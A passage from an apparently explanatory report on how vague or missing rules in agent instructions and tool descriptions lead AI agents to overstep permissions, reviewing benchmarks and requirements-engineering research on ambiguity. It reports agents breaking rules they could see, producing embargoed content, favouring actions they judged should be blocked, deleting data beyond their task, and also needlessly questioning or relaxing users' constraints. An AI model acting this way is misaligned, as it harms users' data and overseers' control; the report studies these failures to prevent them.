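| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

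An unclear goal or context mainly kept agents from finishing tasks, while unclear constraints mainly led them to break rules. Averaged over the versions with ambiguous and missing constraints, compliance fell by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions but broke a rule in every task they finished, so completion rates alone would not reveal the problem.

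The agents rarely asked for clarification. They did so in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5.8% when the constraints were ambiguous and 4.9% when the constraints were missing. A missing goal gets in the way of the work, so the agent notices it, but an agent can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing.

However, the 73 points overstate what happens when someone simply forgets to mention a rule. In the meeting task, the complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles, and the relevant tool's description warns that the tool exposes private information and "is not needed". The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warning, and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opens the profile has arguably done as it was told, but the scoring still applies the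 original rules, which the agent never saw.

The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still forbids material that clearly contains credentials or secrets. But even in this version, the rewritten tool descriptions present the off-limits material as part of submitting the result. The 46.6% compliance rate therefore reflects a request and a tool description that are misleading together. This can easily happen when one person writes the request and another writes the tool, but it differs from a request that is only incomplete.

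The results also seem to conflict with those of Ji and colleagues, who found that an uncertain target was the main cause of out-of-scope actions. In AM-Bench the target is part of the context, and unclear context barely affected compliance. The results probably differ because AM-Bench keeps the rules in the request when it makes the context unclear. In the sales task, the versions with unclear context still include instructions to stay away from protected data and not to rely on archived material as the main source, so an agent that can't tell which file to use has still been told what is off limits. In UnderSpecBench, the name of the target largely sets those limits, so a vague target makes the limits unclear too.

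### Why agents go ahead anyway

Three explanations fit much of this evidence: the agent may have lacked the rule it needed, it may have a general tendency to act, or it may have recognized the problem and gone ahead anyway. Adding the missing rule to the specification should solve the first problem but may do little about the other two.

#### The rule was missing

The best support for this explanation is the complete version in AM-Bench, where agents followed the rules in 98.7% of runs. Models that generally disregarded limits would have done worse. *SudoBench* also supports it, because the models it tested judged far more cases correctly once they had the authorization context.

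It wasn't a demanding test of obedience, though. The complete version told agents that the forbidden tools were both off limits and unnecessary, so they had little reason to use them. High compliance under those conditions is weak evidence that agents will follow a rule that keeps them from finishing a task. Jason Lemkin's agent also had a clear rule, and broke it while trying to get something done.

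#### The agent is biased toward acting

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back when they should. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent that always acts therefore gets half the tasks right but no complete pair. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They were no better at refusing or asking when the task involved changing something than when it only called for a report.

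Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, examined the internal signals for and against calling a tool in six models. When the two signals were equally strong, the models still favored the call. Correcting for this offset reduced unnecessary calls and hardly affected necessary ones. But an unnecessary call is often just a wasted search, so the finding doesn't show that the same offset makes an agent delete things.

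Not all models are biased toward acting. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly better at holding back than at acting in Liu and colleagues' tests, and Haiku 4.5 asked far more often than DeepSeek-v4 in UnderSpecBench. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mistake in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. Their tasks included meeting schedules and apartment choices in which one option suited every reading of the user's preferences, so there was nothing to clarify. Models often asked a question or proposed changing the user's constraints anyway. Models may make both kinds of error because they are bad at telling when a gap in the request affects what they should do.

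#### The agent ignores what it knows

Some of Liu and colleagues' tasks contained a problem that the agent could discover only while working, such as two records that contradict each other. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and carried on. This figure includes both agents that didn't understand what the information implied and agents that disregarded it. In some cases the agent had clearly noticed the problem. GPT-5.4, for example, read out a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, and then produced the protected content.

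*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the gap between judgment and action more directly. Models were given a task, a stated policy and a proposed action that would work but that the policy did not allow. In one format, the model said whether to allow or block the action, and in the other, it chose between that action and alternatives. Qwen3-32B correctly said "block" but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 of 60 cases, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

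Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal states to push the judgment toward "block". This changed the judgment but hardly changed the preferred action. The effect on the action was 1.0% to 3.6% as large as that of an equally strong intervention aimed at the action itself. However, the models were mid-sized open ones, and the study measured which action a model rated as most likely, without letting it carry out a whole task. The result shows that a model can correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still favor it, but not how often leading models do this in practice.

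#### What the designs can separate

UnderSpecBench isolates the effect of wording, because nothing else changes between versions. It can't show whether an agent that guessed had overlooked the other candidates or had seen them and picked one anyway, because both leave the same trace. But agents asked more questions as targets became less certain, which suggests that some models notice the ambiguity at least part of the time.

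AuthorizationBench can't separate the explanations because, by design, nothing the agent could see revealed the boundary. An agent that posts on the forum may have thought the user wouldn't mind, or may not have considered the matter. Running the same tasks with the boundary stated would help. If the 19.2% fell close to zero, missing rules would be the main cause, and any remaining cases would need one of the other explanations.

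AM-Bench compares tasks that state a rule with tasks that omit it, but the versions without the rule also encourage the agent to use the material the rule protects. An agent with no particular bias toward acting might use the material because of that encouragement. A version that deleted the rule and changed nothing else would be a better test of that bias.

Even that would not show whether an agent takes actions it can identify as unpermitted. To test this, an experimenter could stop the agent just before the action in half of the runs and ask whether the user had permitted it, while letting the other runs continue. If agents usually answered "no" when stopped but took the action when not stopped, clearer wording would not be enough to keep them within their permissions.

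## Finding ambiguous wording in a specification

Rereading a specification is a poor way to find its ambiguities. A reader usually takes the first meaning that comes to mind and doesn't notice another. Don Gause, a specialist in software requirements, calls this unrecognized disambiguation and lists too much of it among the five main reasons requirements fail. The writer is even less likely to notice a second meaning, because they already know what they meant.

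Requirements engineers, who work out and write down what a software system must do, have long collected ambiguous wordings. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) is a handbook of them for software specifications and legal contracts. A permission specification resembles both, since it instructs a program and determines what that program may do with other people's property. The tool descriptions and permission rules quoted below are invented unless a source is given.

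### Types of ambiguity

Berry and colleagues sort ambiguity into four classes:

- **Lexical:** a word has several meanings.
- **Syntactic:** a sentence has more than one possible grammatical structure.
- **Semantic:** the words and grammar are clear but the logic isn't, often because "all", "a" and "not" can combine in more than one way.
- **Pragmatic:** the meaning depends on context, such as which noun a pronoun refers to or which event "after two days" counts from.

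They also cover vagueness, as a close relative of ambiguity, but mostly leave missing information aside.

In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues adapted the scheme for engineers whose software must comply with a law. They kept lexical, syntactic and semantic ambiguity, replaced the pragmatic class with unclear references, and also counted vagueness and incompleteness (their term for underspecification) as ambiguity. The broader list suits agents better, because an omitted fact can send an agent to the wrong target just as a double meaning can.

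| Type | Text | The agent might | Or it might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Turn off the disk alert." | Silence the alert that is sounding now | Disable the alert, so that nobody hears about the next full disk |
| Syntactic | "Restart the jobs on the servers that stalled." | Restart only the stalled jobs | Restart every job on the stalled servers |
| Semantic | "Do not delete all snapshots." | Delete nine of the ten | Delete none |
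| Pragmatic or referential | "Delete each export after two days." | Delete it two days after creating it, even if nobody has downloaded it | Wait until two days after somebody downloads it |
| Vagueness | "You may merge small changes without review." | Merge a 40-line change | Send the same change for review |
| Incompleteness | "Moves a file to another folder." | Assume the tool stops if the file name is taken, and call it | Assume the tool overwrites, and check the folder first |

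Researchers disagree about how to classify some ambiguities. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, class unclear pronouns and most "all" and "and/or" problems as syntactic, because brackets and index numbers would remove them. They reserve "semantic" for sentences whose meaning is still unclear after the words and grammar are settled. For example, an instruction to send a notification doesn't specify whether a letter will do, or whether a message that never arrives counts. A reviewer can ignore this dispute because the question to ask the writer is the same under either label.

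### Wordings to check

"All" and plural nouns can leave it unclear whether a statement applies to a group or to each member. Berry and colleagues describe a post office clerk who told a customer that two envelopes "both cost $1.50." The customer handed over two dollars and waited for change, but the clerk had meant $1.50 each. Similarly, an agent with five releases might ask for approval once or five times under the rule "All releases need an approval". "Each release needs its own approval" makes it clear that five approvals are needed. "Any" can also be ambiguous, because "You may delete any test database" could permit the agent to delete one database of its choice or all of them. In a prohibition, "no" is safer than "not" combined with "any" or "all".

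The position of "only" can also make a rule ambiguous. "The agent may only read files in staging" could mean that the agent may read staging files but not change them, which leaves production files unmentioned. It could also mean that the agent may read no files except those in staging, which leaves open whether it may edit them. Berry and colleagues advise putting "only" directly before the words it limits, and they treat the common placement before the verb as an error. Their strict rule works only if the reader follows it too. By their own account, two people who both ignore the rule understand each other better than one who follows it and one who doesn't. Two sentences are safer: "The agent may read files in staging but may not change them. It may not open files anywhere else."

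Leaving out "only" can change what a rule forbids. "Deploy on weekdays" specifies when to deploy but doesn't strictly forbid deploying on a Sunday, whereas "Deploy only on weekdays" does.

Sentences that combine "and" with "or" are ambiguous when they don't show which conditions belong together. For example, permission to restart any service that is "in staging and idle or disposable" could cover every disposable service, even one in production, or only services in staging that are idle or disposable. Programmers may assume that "and" binds more tightly than "or", as it does in logic, but ordinary readers don't follow this rule. Listing one condition per line usually solves the problem. "And" is also ambiguous after "not". An agent told "Do not delete logs and backups" could delete the logs, keep the backups and still comply with one reading of the instruction.

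A modifier may apply to one noun or two. In "Delete logs and backups older than 30 days", the age limit may cover both the logs and the backups, or only the backups. Gervasi and colleagues use the requirement "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month", where the deadline may or may not cover the deletion. They show that layout alone can resolve the ambiguity. If the two actions are bullet points and "within a month" is on its own line below them, the deadline covers both. Tool descriptions are often a single paragraph, so repeating the limit for each noun is more reliable in them.

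An ambiguous pronoun can cause serious errors. "If the backup does not match the database, replace it" may lead an agent to overwrite the backup with a fresh copy, or to restore the database from the backup and lose everything written since. Repeating the noun removes the ambiguity. A bare "this" can also be ambiguous when it refers to a whole idea. In "The agent may rotate keys and restart services. This requires approval", the approval requirement may apply to both actions or only to the restart.

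Passive verbs let a writer leave out who acts. "Production changes must be approved" names no approver, so an agent might ask the system's owner or the user who typed the request, or it might treat a permission checker's verdict as approval. Gervasi and colleagues class a missing actor as absent information. Rewriting the sentence in the active voice forces the writer to name the actor, as in "The on-call engineer must approve each production change."

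### Conditions that leave out the other case

"If the tests pass, the agent may deploy" does not state whether the agent may deploy when the tests fail. Many people would take the rule to forbid it, but others would say the rule doesn't cover failed tests, so an urgent request from the user might be enough to allow deployment.

In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) measured how often readers disagree in this way. They surveyed 104 people who write, check or implement requirements at work. Each person read 12 conditional sentences and answered what happens if the condition is not met. Respondents answered 51% of the time that the sentence does not define what happens, and 46.9% of the time that the result does not occur. In the other 2.1% of answers, they chose an option that the researchers had included to catch careless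 reading.

Readers disagreed even about a familiar system. Four sentences described an automatic car door, which everybody could picture, and 54.3% of the answers about them treated the condition as necessary. For four sentences about aerospace systems, which few participants knew well, 53.1% of the answers left undefined what happens when the condition is not met. Readers largely agreed that "while" means at the same time, but they disagreed about whether "if" and "when" mean that the result comes during the condition, right after it or at some later point.

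The percentages may not apply to permissions. Nearly all the participants worked in Germany and were not native speakers of English, and the sentences described system behavior rather than permissions. "You may deploy if the tests pass" probably suggests "only if" more strongly than a sentence about a car door does. Still, an agent should not have to interpret a rule that divides experienced readers almost in half.

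Fischbach and colleagues recommend always stating the negative case, for example with an "else". Berry and colleagues warn about using "otherwise" after several conditions. Suppose an agent has this rule: "If the file is temporary, delete it. If it is larger than 1 GB, archive it. Otherwise, ask the owner." A small temporary file meets the first condition and fails the second. If "otherwise" means that neither condition holds, the agent deletes the file without asking. If it means only that the second fails, the agent has to ask the owner. The writer can avoid this ambiguity by replacing the last sentence with "If the file is neither temporary nor larger than 1 GB, ask the owner."

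### How well people do with a checklist

Massey and colleagues tested their six types of ambiguity on students in a graduate course on privacy technology, policy and law in spring 2014. After a tutorial, the students had 50 minutes to mark ambiguities in 104 lines of US regulation on electronic health records. The 17 students whose answers were counted found an average of 33.47 each, or about one for every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type, with 9.82 per person, followed by incompleteness with 9.0. Only 2.5% of the ambiguities they marked fell outside the six types. This suggests that the list covers most ambiguities, although people who have just learned six categories are likely to look for those six.

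The students did not agree well on what they had found. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.32 for the number of ambiguities of each type and 0.04 for whether a given paragraph was ambiguous at all. Their backgrounds seem to have affected what they found. Students more interested in policy or business found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness.

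Some of the disagreement was useful. One rule required a system to end a session "after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most participants marked the length of time as unclear, but one noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the system would log everybody out at closing time. Massey and colleagues had missed this reading despite studying the text many times.

Massey and colleagues didn't use an answer key, because they argue that nobody can prove a sentence is clear to a reader who finds it ambiguous. The study therefore can't show how many real problems the students missed or how many of the ones they reported were trivial. It does suggest that a reviewer with a checklist will report many ambiguities, and that another reviewer will report a rather different set.

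### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

A long list of ambiguities is not much help if most of them would never mislead anyone. *Identifying Nocuous Ambiguities in Natural Language Requirements* (Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2006) classifies ambiguities by how readers interpret them. An ambiguity is "nocuous", or harmful, if different readers interpret it differently, and "innocuous", or harmless, if they all settle on the same meaning even though the grammar allows another.

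Chantree and colleagues collected ambiguous phrases from real requirements, along with people's judgments of what each phrase meant. They wrote rules, based largely on which words tend to occur together, that predicted those judgments. The rules filter out the phrases that people read without difficulty, so someone only has to rewrite the harmful ones by hand. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) applied the same idea to pronouns.

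Berry and colleagues' handbook gives a harmless example from a hotel sign, "Any electrical appliance is not allowed in the pool area." By their strict analysis, this bans only some appliance, so a guest could obey it by keeping a single appliance out, but nobody reads it that way. Steve Easterbrook, who had looked for ambiguity in documents for the International Space Station, defended a badly worded ballot measure to them by arguing that wording everybody understands isn't ambiguous. Berry and colleagues accepted that most people would understand the measure, but pointed out that a careful reader who finds both strict and loose wording in one document has to guess which kind each sentence is.

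A more serious weakness of relying on agreement among readers is that they can all be wrong. Berry and colleagues borrow an example in which a system must shut off pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The engineers took this to mean that the level never drops below 100 meters during those seconds. Berry and colleagues read it the same way and saw no ambiguity. But large, fast waves in the tank kept briefly lowering the level below 100 meters, so the water could get dangerously high without triggering the shutoff. The requirement needed to specify some kind of average. Under Chantree and colleagues' definition, the sentence would have counted as harmless until someone who knew about the waves read it.

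An agent's specification has to be clear to the model as well as to people. People on the same team may all know that "the old bucket" is the one they stopped using in March. The ambiguity is harmless among them, but it may mislead an agent that sees only the text.

### Comparing what readers would do

If two reviewers write down different commands for the same sentence, that settles any argument over whether it is ambiguous. Berry and colleagues consider comparing different people's interpretations one of the two most effective ways to find ambiguity, along with explaining an interpretation back to the writer. Both take more effort than searching for suspicious words.

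An experiment with 58 computer science students compared ways of finding ambiguities in a specification of the Tamagotchi, a toy with a virtual pet. One group built formal models of the toy from the text, while another inspected the text with a checklist. One of the ambiguities was in a requirement that pressing two buttons turns the alarm "off", which could mean stopping the current noise or disabling the alarm altogether.

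An agent's specification calls for something simpler than a formal model, because the result that matters is an action on a target. The procedure could go like this:

1. Choose at least three readers: the writer, somebody who knows the system well, and somebody who doesn't. They should not discuss the text beforehand.
2. Give each of them everything the agent will see, including the tool descriptions and standing instructions, together with a realistic list of files, branches or other objects. Include some borderline cases.
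3. Ask each reader to write down the exact actions they would take, the target of each action, and anything they would ask about first. For every rule with a condition, ask what they would do if the condition were not met.
4. Compare the answers with one another and with the writer's. Trace each difference back to a word or an omission, and mark it.
5. Where everybody agrees, ask the person who knows the system whether the agreed action would be safe.

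Step 3 calls for actions because a paraphrase may just repeat the ambiguity. Berry and colleagues describe a restaurant menu that offered "a vegetable and salad or soup" with each main course. A customer asked the waitress to explain the choice, and she repeated the same words. When he then ordered a vegetable, a soup and a salad, she told him he had to choose between the soup and the salad.

Three readers will miss a good deal. Alan Davis, another requirements specialist, suggested giving a sentence to ten people, and even then an eleventh might read it differently. Suppose a sentence has two readings, and a share $q$ of all readers take the less common one. The chance that $n$ independent readers all agree, and so reveal nothing, is

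$$(1-q)^n + q^n$$

If one reader in five takes the less common reading, three readers will all agree, and so miss the ambiguity, 52% of the time. That falls to 33% with five readers and 11% with ten. For an almost even split, like the one over conditionals, three readers miss the ambiguity only about a quarter of the time. A small panel will therefore usually catch the wordings that divide people most, but it will usually miss a reading that occurs to one person in twenty.

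### What language-model detectors achieve

Traditional detection tools search for suspicious words and sentence patterns. They are useful for finding every "all", "only" and "appropriate" in a long document, but are poor at detecting ambiguity that depends on what the reader knows. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, Nair and Anish (2026) used language models to look for this kind of ambiguity, in effect automating the comparison of different readers' interpretations.

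Their system first has a model pick out unclear terms in a requirement and write a question about each. It then searches the rest of the specification for answers. If any question remains open, the system looks for relevant passages in three sets of Wikipedia pages, which stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. When the passages from the three sets differ too much, it flags the requirement as ambiguous.

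Nair and Anish tested this on two specifications for road and weather systems, in which experts had marked 76 of 288 requirements as ambiguous. The best of four models, GPT-4o-mini, reached a recall of about 0.75, and on one of the documents the other three scored only 0.60 to 0.64. This recall is a macro-average, which normally means an average over the ambiguous and the clear requirements, so it does not mean that the model caught three-quarters of the ambiguities. The model missed the ambiguity in a requirement to work out "pothole severity" from vehicle data, for example. It also raised false alarms over trivial points, such as what a "cache" was.

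The scores come from only about 115 requirements, because the researchers used the rest to tune the system. The experts also saw GPT-4's interpretations while marking, which may have drawn their attention to the sort of problem a model detects. But all four models are small and well behind those of late 2026, so a current model may do much better.

Another approach has a model translate each requirement into formal logic several times and checks whether the translations agree. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), this method flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. For now, it seems sensible to use a detector alongside other reviewers, checking what it flags and treating the absence of a flag as only weak evidence that the wording is clear.

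### Marking up the cleanup request

The researcher's request was "Clean up the stale experiment artifacts for tickets 100 to 120", and the tool description was "Removes old artifacts." A reviewer who goes through both with the checklist could mark six points:

| Wording | Fault | What readers could disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| "old" | Vagueness | How old an artifact must be, and whether the tool checks |
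| "stale" | Vagueness | Whether an artifact that nobody has opened for six weeks counts |
| "stale experiment artifacts" | Syntactic ambiguity | Whether the artifact has to be stale or the experiment |
| "100 to 120" | Lexical ambiguity | Whether ticket 120 is included |
| No owner named | Incompleteness | Whether the colleague's nine artifacts are included |
| No environment named | Incompleteness | Whether the five artifacts in production are included |

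The ambiguity in the ticket range is probably harmless, since nearly everybody would include ticket 120. The grammatical ambiguity in "stale experiment artifacts" is easier to overlook and could matter more. Last year's files from a project that is still running should be removed if "stale" describes the artifacts, but kept if it describes the experiment.

A search for suspicious words would find "old" and "stale", but not the missing owner or environment, because there is no word to search for. Comparing the actions readers would take can reveal these omissions, even if no reader notices that anything is missing. Suppose three readers each get the bucket's listing and write down the paths they would delete. The researcher lists 26, a teammate 35 and a newcomer all 40. The nine paths that only the researcher left out all belong to the colleague, and the five that only the newcomer included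 are all in production, which shows that the request didn't specify an owner or an environment.

However, the reviewer would learn nothing about "stale" from the lists if every artifact in the listing had been untouched for two years. To test that word, the reviewer has to add some artifacts that are a few weeks old.

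## Deciding which ambiguities are worth fixing

A reviewer with a checklist can find a fault in almost any paragraph of a specification, and fixing every fault takes time. Requirements engineers disagree about how much of this work is worthwhile. Some experiments show that careful readers miss ambiguities, which then cause mistakes. But researchers who traced defects in real software to their causes found that ambiguity had produced hardly any of them.

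### Ambiguities get past careful readers

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues had student teams at two German universities turn a nine-page description of the Tamagotchi toy into a precise model of its behavior. The description contained 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 contradictions. Each team worked for at least 100 hours and had to report every problem it noticed. The teams in Kaiserslautern could question the description's author, who played the customer. The teams in Munich ran short of time and effectively had nobody to ask.

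| What happened to the defect | Ambiguities | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| The team reported it (Kaiserslautern) | 14% | 39% |
| The team got it right without asking (Kaiserslautern) | 57% | 16% |
| The team misread it, with a customer to ask (Kaiserslautern) | 20% | 4% |
| The team misread it, with no customer to ask (Munich) | 37% | 13% |

The teams reported few ambiguities because they often didn't notice them. They wrote one meaning into the model, usually the right one. When it was the wrong one, the requirement became what *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Kamsties and Paech, 2000) calls "unambiguously wrong". The model was precise, so nothing in it would make a reviewer suspicious.

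Omissions may be more dangerous for agents than they look in this table. The study counted only omissions that a reader could spot without knowing the field. When a team overlooked one, it often stayed in the model as a gap that somebody could fill later. An agent that deletes files can't leave a gap, because every deletion needs a target.

The comparison between the two cities is rough, since each city had only three teams and every team used a different modeling language. Still, it makes sense that teams with nobody to ask misread more.

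Looking for ambiguities directly works only slightly better than hoping to notice them along the way. In Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, three reviewers who spent 4.5 hours in total found 18% of the ambiguities with a general method and 25% with one tailored to the kind of system. The paper argues that reviewers don't need to find them all, because the modeling teams had interpreted 72% correctly. But that figure comes from the teams that could ask the customer. The Munich teams, which could not, interpreted only 55% correctly.

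### Ambiguity caused few of the defects in real projects

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a failed project to build a data-processing system. The contractor had spent more than 40,000 hours on it, against an estimate of 10,000, and the project was cancelled after independent testers found over 100 blocking problems. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

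Three experienced professionals each wrote down how they interpreted 102 of the 279 requirements, and their interpretations differed for 66. But de Bruijn and Dekkers then examined 40 of the 109 most serious problems and found that ambiguity had caused only one. It came from a requirement that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame". Making them fast enough took about 550 hours, or 2% of the budget overrun.

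*Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar conclusion about a successful project with 205 requirements. It attributed three of 100 sampled defects to ambiguity, and all three were easy to repair, according to the summary in Ribeiro (2016), *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*.

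Ribeiro objects that both studies relied on random samples, which could easily miss a rare but very expensive ambiguity. The objection is fair in general but weaker against de Bruijn and Dekkers, who read all 109 problems first and made sure that the five most likely to involve ambiguity were among the 40.

In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) set out to prove the two studies wrong. They searched three specifications for ambiguities that people tend not to notice, such as a misplaced "only" or a pronoun with two possible meanings, because these were the most likely to survive every review. According to Ribeiro's thesis, these averaged one per 15 pages, ranging from one per 3 pages to one per 56. The chief requirements engineer of each project then reviewed the ones most likely to do damage. None had caused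 an expensive problem, because the engineers on each project had all read them the same way without realizing there was another reading.

Ribeiro and Berry therefore confirmed that ambiguities survive review, but not that they do harm. Their evidence on harm comes from one person per project, who may not have known about every problem. But the result is more convincing because the researchers were looking for harm and found none.

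These studies are much less reassuring about underspecification. Five of de Bruijn and Dekkers' 40 problems concerned something the specification had no requirement for. The contractor had accepted another 27 as its own mistakes, but de Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of those and found no requirement behind nine. So at least 14 of the 40 problems concerned something the specification didn't cover. De Bruijn and Dekkers would class the nine as requests for new features, which is reasonable in a contract dispute. The distinction matters less to someone instructing an agent, because either way the text left out something that was wanted.

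### Which human safeguards still work with an agent

Human teams get several chances to correct a misreading before it does damage. In the failed project, the developers knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, and the budget included 180 hours of workshops to clarify them. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a better-looking document might have done more harm, because the developers would have had less reason to question it.

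An agent can also ask questions, if its software lets it and somebody is there to answer, but this safeguard is weakest for the gaps that are hardest to notice. The agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about missing limits, and the researcher's cleanup request looks clear.

AI agents have some of the background knowledge that developers use to resolve ambiguities. Kamsties, Berry and Paech mention a requirements document with 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project or its field. A language model has extensive information about most technical fields, so it should resolve many of the second kind as well as a developer would. But it lacks information such as what the team agreed at lunch, or that a colleague still needs last year's results, unless somebody has written this down where the agent will read it.

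Whether review can catch a misreading in time depends on what the agent does. A developer who misreads a requirement writes the wrong code, but a tester can find the error before anyone relies on it. An agent that writes code on a separate branch works under similar conditions, so the reassuring studies probably apply to it. They don't apply to an agent that deletes files from a live system, because the deletion takes effect before anyone can review it. The Claude Code agent that followed the junctions finished deleting in under two minutes.

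Agents also reread the same text far more often. Once a development team has built a feature, it has settled on one meaning of the requirement, right or wrong. An agent interprets a standing instruction or a tool description again in every session. If it misreads a sentence in 2% of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in 100 sessions is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

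An ambiguity that a development team would probably get away with can therefore catch up with an agent's users eventually.

On the other hand, an agent's instructions are often quicker to fix. De Bruijn and Dekkers took about half a day to rewrite five requirements, without checking the new wording with the customer, and the average length grew from 25 words to 46. At that rate, rewriting every ambiguous requirement in the specification would have taken around 18 days. The researcher can add a few words to the cleanup request in under a minute. A company with several hundred tool descriptions has a job more like the contractor's and has to choose where to start.

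### LHAW: removing information and watching what happens

One way to choose is to leave something out on purpose and see whether it makes a difference. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with long tasks from three existing benchmarks. A language model picked out pieces of information in each task, such as a file name or a spending limit, and removed one or two of them. Agents then attempted the incomplete task several times, and the results determined the class of the gap:

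- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed, and the attempts ended in different ways.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the results varied.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeded with the same result, so the agents had reliably filled the gap themselves.

The published set has 285 incomplete tasks. A hundred of them come from MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on tools from many MCP servers. The scores below are the share of those tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completed in at least one of three attempts.

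| Class of gap | Complete instructions | With the gap | With the gap and a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Divergent (30 tasks) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Benign (20 tasks) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Much of this pattern follows from the method. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models could complete, which guarantees the 1.00, and they defined outcome-critical gaps as those where agents failed. The recovery to 0.70 is more informative because it means the agent could often work out what was missing, ask for it and use the answer. However, the simulated user was always available and knew exactly what Pu and colleagues had removed.

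The middle row probably makes divergent gaps look safer than they are. An agent that got every task right once and wrong twice would score 1.00. One success in three attempts may be good enough for drafting a report, where the user can throw away the bad versions, but not for deleting files.

Completion rates also depended on the kind of information missing. Opus 4.5 completed 92% of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term, but only 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time range. The 92% is imprecise because only a dozen tasks lacked background knowledge, but the result fits the idea that a model can supply general knowledge but not a particular person's choice.

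Pu and colleagues also compared deleting a detail with replacing it with something vague. In one task, the exact color code for a table's header became "a specific shade of blue". They made this comparison with only one small model, Gemini 3 Flash, which completed 29.6% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks after deletions and 19.2% after vague replacements. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume confidently that it knows which file is meant, while an omission is easier to notice. If the result holds for other models, replacing an exact limit with a vague one may be worse than dropping it.

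#### Completion scores and out-of-scope actions

LHAW measures whether the agent finished the task, which is little evidence of whether it touched anything else. AM-Bench showed that results on these two questions can differ widely. A gap that LHAW classes as benign could therefore be dangerous.

LHAW also discards the cases most like an out-of-scope action. If a request to find users "between the age of 18-34" is shortened to a request to find all users, agents will consistently do the second task well. Pu and colleagues remove such cases because the shortened request is a valid new task with nothing obviously missing. This makes sense for a study of when agents need help, but the researcher's request has this same problem. Without the "my", "Clean up my stale artifacts" is a valid request to delete the colleague's files too.

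The method is more useful here than the scores. A reviewer of a permission specification could also remove or add a detail and run the agent several times on a copy of the data. The reviewer would then compare the lists of objects the agent changed instead of checking whether it finished.

### An order of repair

Two questions are enough to prioritize most ambiguities. Would different readings lead to different actions? If so, could somebody undo the wrong action?

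The wording can stay as it is if every plausible reading leads to the same action, or if the user would be happy with any of the results. Kamsties and Paech point out that authors sometimes leave a requirement open on purpose, and that only the author can say whether they did. A user who asks an agent to "pick a sensible file name" doesn't need to be more specific.

If different readings of a specification lead to different actions but the wrong one is easy to reverse, fixing the ambiguity can wait. Among such ambiguities, it makes sense to start with those in the text that agents read most often. If the wrong action is hard to reverse, somebody should fix the wording before the agent runs.

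"Undo" has to cover the consequences as well as the data. Railway recovered PocketOS's database, but not in time for the customers who came to pick up their cars. Taking down a post an hour later doesn't undo the publication of private code either.

In the cleanup example, the second question has no answer yet, because the tool description leaves open whether the removal is permanent. The researcher should find this out before spending any time on the wording, and should check the particular tool the agent uses, since at Railway only deletions made through the website came with an undo period. Until somebody has checked, the safe assumption is that the artifacts will be gone for good, which gives this order:

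| Priority | Fault | Would the readings lead to different actions? | What would a wrong deletion cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No environment named | Yes, for the 5 artifacts in production | Live services could fail before anybody restored the files |
| 2 | No owner named | Yes, for the colleague's 9 artifacts | The colleague could lose results that the researcher can't recreate |
| 3 | "old" in the tool description | Yes, if the agent relies on an age check that the tool doesn't make | Recent work, for anybody whose agent uses the tool |
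| 4 | "stale" | Yes, if some artifacts are only a few weeks old | Recent work, which the researcher might be able to reproduce |
| 5 | "stale experiment artifacts" | Only if an experiment in this range is still running | Earlier results from that experiment |
| 6 | "100 to 120" | Only for ticket 120 | The artifacts for one ticket |

"Old" and "stale" put much the same artifacts at risk. Fixing "old" takes priority because it is in the tool description and can mislead an agent in every session that uses the tool, whereas "stale" is in a request the researcher will probably type only once.

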